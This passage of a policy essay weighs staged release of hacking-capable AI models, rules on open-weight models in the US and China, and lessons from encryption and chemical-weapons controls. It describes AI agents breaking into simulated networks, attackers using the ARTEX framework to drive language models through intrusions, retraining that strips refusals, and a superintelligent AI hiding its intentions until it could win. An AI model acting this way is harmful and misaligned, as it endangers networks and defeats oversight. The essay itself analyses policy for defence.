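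The precedent is encouraging for large software companies but less so for everyone else, because a program that reports a possible flaw leaves an attacker much more work than a model that can also write the exploit and move through the network. Resilience is also hard to enforce, because it needs money and competence from thousands of separate organisations, whereas staged release needs the cooperation of a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government has been poor at this kind of coordination, and that politicians are drawn to restrictions partly because the executive can impose them alone.

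### Hospitals, small organisations and vaccines

A delay of a few months is probably too short for many organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after a new round of AISI tests in December, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. A software company may manage that, but a hospital that depends on an old scanner, or a water company with decades-old control equipment, may have to replace expensive machinery first. No release delay so far would be long enough to budget for the replacements, let alone install them.

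Criminals are also already using AI to break into networks, without an open-weight Mythos. The FBI warned in November that, since at least August, attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that directs language models through a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes attacks on healthcare, energy and many other sectors, some of which went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. Most of the attackers' installations used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. ARTEX's author withdrew it in October, but copies are still circulating, according to Greig's (2026) *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

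Badly defended organisations are already vulnerable to models weaker than Mythos, even though this evidence does not show that attackers have an ability equal to that of Mythos. Delay at the frontier cannot keep those weaker models from attackers. The relevant buffer has therefore run out for these organisations, which now have to rely on ordinary repair and recovery. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund this work, including AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day campaign the FBI has begun to help organisations defend themselves. The campaign is a reasonable start, but it is far too short for replacing old equipment.

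AI models also keep improving while defenders catch up. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted route in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't prove that they could defeat a capable security team. But if open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, they will be able to do the same by July 2027. Organisations that spent 2026 preparing for Mythos will then face considerably more capable models.

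Other objections to selective access are that it favours large firms and that a private company decides who gets in. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced defensive tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations, or at best one in a thousand. Anthropic can answer that it chose partners whose software many others use. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The patch protects anyone who installs it, whether or not they are part of Glasswing.

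That answer works well for shared software but poorly for local weaknesses. ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old internal services, which a large vendor's patch often won't fix. Small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools, instructions and public support, as *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues. A fairer staged release would therefore reserve some early access and some paid help for organisations with no security staff. But admitting more users makes leaks and misuse more likely, so the developer cannot admit everyone who asks.

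The timetable is worse in biology. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing drugs that work against many viruses and a universal flu vaccine. Governments can buy masks within months, but drugs and vaccines take much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, with enormous public funding, and researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. AISI's figures apply only to hacking, but if the lag in biology is at all similar, a new vaccine programme started at the first warning would finish too late.

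Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs more than a model, including materials, equipment and laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act on those steps now by tracking dangerous materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Hacking has no comparable physical stage at which to stop an attacker. A few months' delay is therefore most useful against hacking, where defenders can use the time to patch software, while protection against biological attacks has to rely more on controlling materials and laboratories.

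## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Staged release of a model such as Claude Mythos works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Some proposals would therefore restrict open-weight models directly, with measures ranging from a ban on downloading certain models to mandatory tests before release. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so a US rule may not reach their developers.

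### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, close an account, or correct a fault for everyone at once. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot see them, and keep an old version after a safer one comes out. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing the model later would have no practical effect. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's main defence of openness, also concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

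Users can train away a model's refusals, so a lasting safeguard would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to undo the safeguard by further training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards, which usually failed within a few dozen steps.

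A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. The attack was small. By a standard estimate, its 300 million tokens of training would take a single H100 about nine hours, and a well-funded group could do far more. Much larger models might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful.

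Some Chinese developers began reducing their models' hacking skills in 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did so before releasing Hy4 in November and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether these reductions would survive retraining. They probably wouldn't if the companies only taught the models to refuse.

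### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

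Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from limiting open models on safety grounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks it was responding more specifically to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models. He also attributes part of Nvidia's enthusiasm to commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent them out, so both gain when customers have many models to choose from.

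Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, did not sign. It said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). Alexander calls this ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's position would exclude most leading open models, but the company has not openly asked for a ban.

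The signatories argue first that organisations benefit from owning the models they use. A hospital that holds a model's weights can keep its patients' data in the building, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change how it behaves. They add that open weights let many companies compete to serve the same model, which keeps prices down. Outside researchers can also examine an open model and test safeguards on it, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that only its developer can see. Finally, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need something comparable. This last argument is strongest for the small organisations that Anthropic did not admit to Project Glasswing.

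The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, where public inspection has often improved security. The comparison is weaker when the danger comes from the user. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source code can publish a fix that most users will want to install, but a criminal who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a safer version.

The main argument for restriction is that a release reaches everyone, so a very small share of malicious users may be enough to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz adds that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it. The logic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a government needs some power to stop a release. It doesn't settle whether any present model is dangerous enough to justify using that power.

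### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on frontier models the day before the letter appeared. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it. The bill would not ban open weights or require developers to get permission to publish them.

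The developer of such a model would have to publish a report by the time of release, covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of any risk assessments. A company that first sold access and later released the weights might need to publish a second report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control, within 72 hours.

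Larger companies would have more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the next tier at over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Companies in that tier would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A licensed outside organisation would also have to continuously assess companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

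The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By default, the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. An order could stop a release before the weights were published, but it would do much less afterwards. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not apply to a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.

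The threshold would also exclude the leading Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed it. As algorithms become more efficient, more capable models will fall below the threshold, but the bill would let the regulator only raise it.

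The bill lets a regulator move the compute threshold only upwards, which would free more models from the rules. This weakens the complaint of a critic Mowshowitz describes, who admitted that the bill would not kill open source but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds.

A second bill from the same period, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access to it. Mowshowitz notes that it exempts open-weight models, since no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

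### Who would have to comply

A ban on downloading is the least enforceable of all the proposals. It would have to bind everyone with an internet connection, but a download looks like any other large file transfer, and people can also share copies on a disk. The government could punish an American university for openly using Kimi K3 but could do little about a criminal gang abroad, so the ban would mainly burden people who obey it.

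Duties on hosting sites would involve far fewer actors. Many people get their models from Hugging Face, and a regulator can check the site's public listings. Removing a model would make casual use less convenient, but determined users could turn to a Chinese site or a file-sharing network. A slightly modified copy would also not match the file on the regulator's list.

Such duties may work better if applied to cloud companies, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes and would need at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $30,000 a chip, that is about $540,000, so most users will rent. Some Chinese developers already sell through American clouds, as Z.AI does through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to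 exert control over key tech* (2026). A cloud company could check its customers and stop obvious attacks, but it would have to monitor their work, which would reduce the privacy that makes open weights attractive. It also could not monitor smaller models that run on private machines.

Procurement bans are easy to enforce because the government controls its own purchases and can write the rule into contracts. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Such bans can protect official data from a foreign supplier and may deprive a Chinese company of some business. They have no effect on hackers, because they apply only to the government and its contractors.

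Testing before release would apply only to developers whose models might cross some threshold of ability. For an open-weight model, the tests must allow for later tampering. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers retrained the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the weights. The method is sensible, but it shows only what one team managed with the techniques of the time.

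A legal duty to run such tests would be enforceable against American developers, who publish under their own names and have offices a regulator can visit. In early August the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not make it public (Center for American Progress, 2026). A legal duty would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights, but neither could make the company wait. A strict American rule might therefore hold back American open models while equally capable Chinese ones remained available. To avoid this, a regulator could compare each model with the best open model already published and block only those that would add a serious new danger.

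US policy is also moving towards more openness. Mowshowitz reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several laboratories in July to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. A government that wants to promote open models is unlikely to accept a broad ban on them.

### What Beijing has done

In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met developers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need an export licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

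ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that exceed the parameter limit, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid the limit by building slightly smaller models, though the rules might still cover those that rank highly. Developers also have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because the controls would not cover technology already public.

The ministry distinguishes between the different ways in which a covered model can reach foreign users:

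| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the October proposal |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or paid connection to the developer's servers | Not controlled |
| As weights that are already public | Not controlled |
| As a new open-weight release | Licence needed, but possibly granted automatically |
| On overseas servers that the Chinese developer owns | Licence needed, but possibly granted automatically |
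| As weights licensed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Automatic licences are still only a proposal, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). But exporters have had to register covered transfers since 16 October. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. So for now, Beijing is recording open releases more than preventing them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop them if it chose.

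Beijing's draft would go further with some hacking tools, prohibiting exports of AI technology for generating malicious code if it met certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It's unclear how this would apply to a general model that happens to be good at hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the scope of the proposed controls was unsettled as of 20 November.

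Chinese companies have also become more cautious. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Z.AI carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3. Government pressure may not explain all of this, since Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

An agreement between the United States and China on releasing open-weight models would at first have to bind the two governments and perhaps a dozen companies, although a capable open developer in a third country could later undermine it. Because an open release is public, both governments would notice a breach at once, but they could not reverse it. They would therefore have to agree on tests to run before publication. China could use its existing licensing system for this, but the United States has no equivalent.

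The two governments' interests only partly overlap. The Chinese ministry says it wants to prevent non-state actors from using AI against critical infrastructure, a threat that also worries American officials. But releasing open-weight models has won Chinese companies users and trust around the world, and Beijing has little reason to give that up and leave the advantage to American closed models. A general limit on open weights is less plausible than a narrow agreement to withhold models that give substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

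### Whether to wait for a small disaster

Alexander expects open-weight AI to prove unsustainable in the long run, but advises safety advocates not to campaign for a ban now. In his view, voters and politicians resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then overreact once one has begun. He therefore thinks advocates should use their political influence to seek preventive rules only where waiting for the first harm would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects criminal misuse of open weights to begin with small harms that governments would respond to, so he does not think it calls for preventive rules now.

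Alexander's judgement of the politics seems sound. Most of the American technology industry signed the letter, and he knows of no safety organisation that works mainly on opposing open weights. He also thinks the supporters of openness have a valid point about ownership and deserve a chance to show that their defences work.

For hacking, small harms did come first. CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX in November. Neither led to an American ban on open weights. The more visible response came from Beijing and the Chinese developers. This suggests that governments can tolerate a good deal of harm before they act, though it doesn't refute Alexander, who had billions of dollars of damage in mind.

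Biology is a harder case. Alexander argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that would have killed one person might kill two and set off a panic. He acknowledges the main objection, that such attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one before AI makes them far deadlier, but replies that AI will probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

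A simple calculation shows how much depends on the frequency. If attempts occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having no warning during an interval of *T* years is

*chance of no warning = e^(−rT)*

If the effect of AI on biological attacks grew tenfold each year, it would go from a doubling to a thousandfold increase in about 2.7 years. The chance that no attempt would occur in that time to give warning is about 7 per cent if there is one attempt a year on average, and 58 per cent if there is one every five years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the rate of growth or the rate of attempts.

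An attempted attack serves as a warning only if investigators recognise that AI assisted it. Open weights make this harder to recognise because no company holds a record of the attacker's questions. Authorities can also misread a small attack. In June 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people in Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. The police at first suspected a local resident, and nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo underground.

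A warning must also come early enough for governments to act before anyone publishes a model capable of causing the larger disaster. A ban passed afterwards could only prevent further releases, because published weights cannot be recalled. Alexander points out that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn of the danger. Six months is little time for the United States to pass a law, especially if China also has to agree.

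His advice is therefore convincing for a general ban and for most hacking, but much less so for models that could help someone cause an epidemic. He allows for policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict open weights. Testing models for dangerous biological abilities before release and filtering their training data would both fit that description. Both would require far less political capital than a ban, though the letter's signatories might still resist a binding rule, since they want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

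## The "genie is out of the bottle" objection, tested on encryption and chemical weapons

People who say the genie is out of the bottle think AI has already spread too far for governments to contain. They are right about published weights, which nobody can recall, but many of them also think it is too late for rules on chips, new releases and future training. Strong encryption and chemical weapons offer some evidence on this broader claim, since neither requires a material as rare as plutonium. American limits on encryption exports had largely collapsed by 2000, but almost every country has accepted a ban on chemical weapons.

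### Copies, knowledge and rivals

The objection combines a claim about copies, a claim about knowledge and a claim about rivals, and each would prove something different.

In *China has all but caught up*, written after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the objection to copies of existing models. Reviewing the US government's options, he dismisses a ban on open models because "the cat is already out of the bag". Even under a ban, he writes, such models would thrive on the dark web and in countries that still allowed them. If he is right, no law can take existing models away from people who want them, but governments may still be able to influence which models come next. Marcus doesn't claim otherwise. His preferred option would require extensive new law, because it would outlaw closed models and commit the United States and China to making AI a public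 good.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, rely more on the claim about knowledge. They expect rivals, especially states, to match frontier abilities within months because the core techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, draw a similar conclusion from the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They think a system modelled on nuclear safeguards is "no longer sufficient" when a strong model is cheap to train and runs on local hardware, where no provider can watch for misuse.

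If the knowledge is public, governments cannot base controls on secrecy, but a developer who knows the methods still needs chips. Pan and Cheng overstate how far DeepSeek changed this, since training its V3 model still took millions of chip-hours. They still want governments to act, and propose a global tax on AI products based on how much each could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with credits for developers who help prevent such attacks.

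The claim about rivals is common among American politicians. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that rushed regulation would mean losing "the race to China", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. National Review made much the same argument in an editorial. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that competitors "can and will replicate" advanced AI, and that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. It also notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

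If rivals will go on regardless, a country that restrains itself alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But that supports an agreement between rivals at least as well as it supports having no rules. The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because one determined rival can catch up quickly while most other countries never do. The Soviet Union ended the US monopoly in 1949, but 77 years later only nine states have the bomb.

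### How the United States tried to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who finds no other weakness has to try them one by one:

*time to try every key = 2ⁿ ÷ keys tested per second*

A 40-bit encryption key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the machine would take 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key, nine days to try every 56-bit key, and about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

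The US government treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department put it on the Munitions List beside tanks, missiles and submarines, as the lawyer Cindy Cohn explains on the podcast Darknet Diaries. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but needed a licence to export it. From 1992 the department generally let companies export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

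According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to learn about new products, which companies had to show the government when they sought a licence. They did not expect to keep it out of foreign hands forever, and senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to eavesdrop would eventually shrink. Their aim was therefore closer to Toner's adaptation buffer than to permanent denial.

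By then the knowledge was already public. In 1977 the government had issued the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit method, for its own unclassified data. Academics made major advances in the same decade, including public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. According to the National Research Council, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned a professional society that a talk on this work by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. From 1980 cryptographers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. An industry survey in October 1994 counted 870 encryption products, 394 of them made by companies outside the United States.

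### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal officials investigated for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

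Netscape, which made the leading web browser, tried to comply with the export rules by producing one version with 40-bit keys for foreigners and another with 128-bit keys for Americans. But people downloaded the browser for free, so Netscape had no practical way to keep the stronger version in the United States, according to a computing book published by Packt.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, and the government said he needed a licence to publish its source code. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not make him ask permission to publish it. A federal appeals court agreed with him in May 1999. The decision set no lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules before a second ruling. Judges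 in other cases disagreed about whether code is mainly something people read or something a machine runs. A law against publishing model weights would probably face a similar challenge, though a file of numbers that nobody can read looks less like speech than Bernstein's program did.

The government had meanwhile looked for a compromise. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left a spare key with the authorities. Nearly all the written comments opposed the proposal. Officials adopted it as a voluntary standard anyway, then tried to promote spare keys by giving better export terms to products that had them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records how they gradually gave up the effort.

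| Date | What American companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| From 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the maker agreed to develop a spare-key system within two years |
| 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys and no such promise, after one government review |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a review, except to seven countries listed as sponsors of terrorism |

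### Why the encryption controls failed

All three claims in the objection were true of encryption. The methods were in print, copies of PGP were abroad, and foreign companies sold products that American law did not cover. New versions of an encryption program also required nothing scarce, because people could write and run them on personal computers.

As computers got faster, 40-bit keys became easier to break, so the permitted products protected their users less and honest customers had more reason to want stronger encryption. A limit on key length therefore needs regular revision, as does a compute threshold for AI.

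Trade probably did more than the courts to end the controls. Banks, shops and software companies needed secure connections to do business online, and American firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who could offer longer keys. The controls also weakened security for millions of ordinary users abroad, who relied on whatever encryption their browser offered, while criminals and foreign spies could easily get PGP. In 2015, years after the controls ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick a browser into using it.

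The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the episode a cautionary tale for export controls on open AI technology, according to CEPA. It argues that the controls left innocent users abroad less secure, with little evidence that they achieved their aims. The harm to users is well supported, but whether the controls achieved their aims is harder to judge, because the best evidence would be the messages that government agencies read during the 1990s, which the government would not have published. The controls may have given the agencies several more years of easy eavesdropping, but only on people who did not take much care.

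Congress had more success when it based a law on purpose. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the final law covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. It does not restrict chemistry textbooks. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction on a much larger scale.

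### The general purpose criterion

Chemical weapons are hard to regulate because the recipes have been in the scientific literature for decades and many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres in 1915. Factories use phosgene, another First World War gas, to make plastics. A treaty that banned all dangerous chemicals would have closed much of the chemical industry.

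The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans chemicals according to their intended use. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or any precursor that could be used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. These purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could not justify holding several tonnes.

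The criterion also covers poisons that the diplomats had never heard of. Soviet chemists had secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok, which the treaty's original lists did not name. The treaty still prohibited the 2018 Novichok attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, because the attackers used a toxic chemical to harm people. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. A compute threshold for AI, by contrast, would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

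Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts some chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how useful they are as weapons and how much industry needs them.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for permitted purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Limited, such as in inks | Countries declare plants that handle more than a set amount, usually one tonne a year |
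| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Large-scale industry | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted | Chlorine | Water treatment and much else | The general purpose criterion alone |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none had done so by 2025. Members must pass laws that apply the ban to their own citizens and companies. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, separately requires every state to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from terrorists. Pan and Cheng want governments to confirm that this duty extends to dangers created by AI.

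### The record of the chemical weapons ban

Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Under the OPCW's supervision, Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Both still knew how to make more, which makes this the best evidence against the idea that governments can never give up a weapon once the knowledge exists.

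Two members have nevertheless broken the ban. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed by mid-2014. Syrian forces kept using chlorine and sarin after that. OPCW investigators held the air force responsible for attacks including the one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Inspectors had reported gaps in Syria's declaration for years, but Russia shielded the government from punishment by the Security Council. The Salisbury attack suggests that Russia's own declaration was also incomplete. In both cases investigators established what had happened, but other governments lacked the will or the means to stop it.

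Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, is a better test of whether public knowledge is enough. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and front companies to buy ingredients. It built a plant that it hoped would make 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant never worked properly. For the Tokyo attack in March 1995, the cult's chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch, which killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, apparently without harming anyone. The treaty had not yet taken effect, and Japan passed a specific law against making sarin only after the Tokyo attack, so the cult's incompetence probably saved more lives than any rule did.

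This is only slightly reassuring about AI, because the cult lacked practical skill, and a capable model might supply some of it by helping someone diagnose a failed reaction. The precedent supports controls on ingredients and equipment, which the cult needed however much it knew. It is much weaker support for assuming that public knowledge will remain as hard to use as it was in 1995.

### A biological ban without inspectors

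The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test of purpose. It bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate, only a few permanent staff in Geneva. Negotiators spent six years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies.

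Soon after signing the treaty in 1972, the Soviet Union broke it by setting up a secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The wider effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

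In this case a rival did continue its programme, for almost twenty years, but the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, which President Richard Nixon had ended in 1969 when the weapons already worked. American leaders could accept this restraint because they thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield and because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expected AI to decide a war would find restraint much harder to justify.

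Inspections may not be the only reason the chemical weapons treaty has a better record than the biological one, because the weapons themselves also differ. Chemical stockpiles are large and need bunkers, shells and guards, which inspectors can count. A biological programme can begin with a vial and grow what it needs. Model weights are closer to the vial, since a single copy is enough, while a data centre, with its thousands of chips and its power lines, is more like a chemical plant.

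### Released models and the next training run

Recalling a released model is even less realistic than recalling PGP was in 1996, because copying has become easier and many companies depend on open-weight models. American export rules also generally exempt software its maker has published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

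A government can cut off access to a model that stays on its developer's servers, whereas three years of investigating Zimmermann did not stop the spread of PGP. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so within days it switched both models off for all its customers.

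The order was crude and may have been illegal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has traditionally treated access as an export only if the technology itself is transferred. The department could reply that customers might extract a model's abilities through distillation. But its rules exclude ordinary compiled programs from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code. At least one plaintiff had sued by 23 June. A court may decide that Commerce needs a new law to issue such orders, but this one showed that a government can still restrict access to a hosted model.

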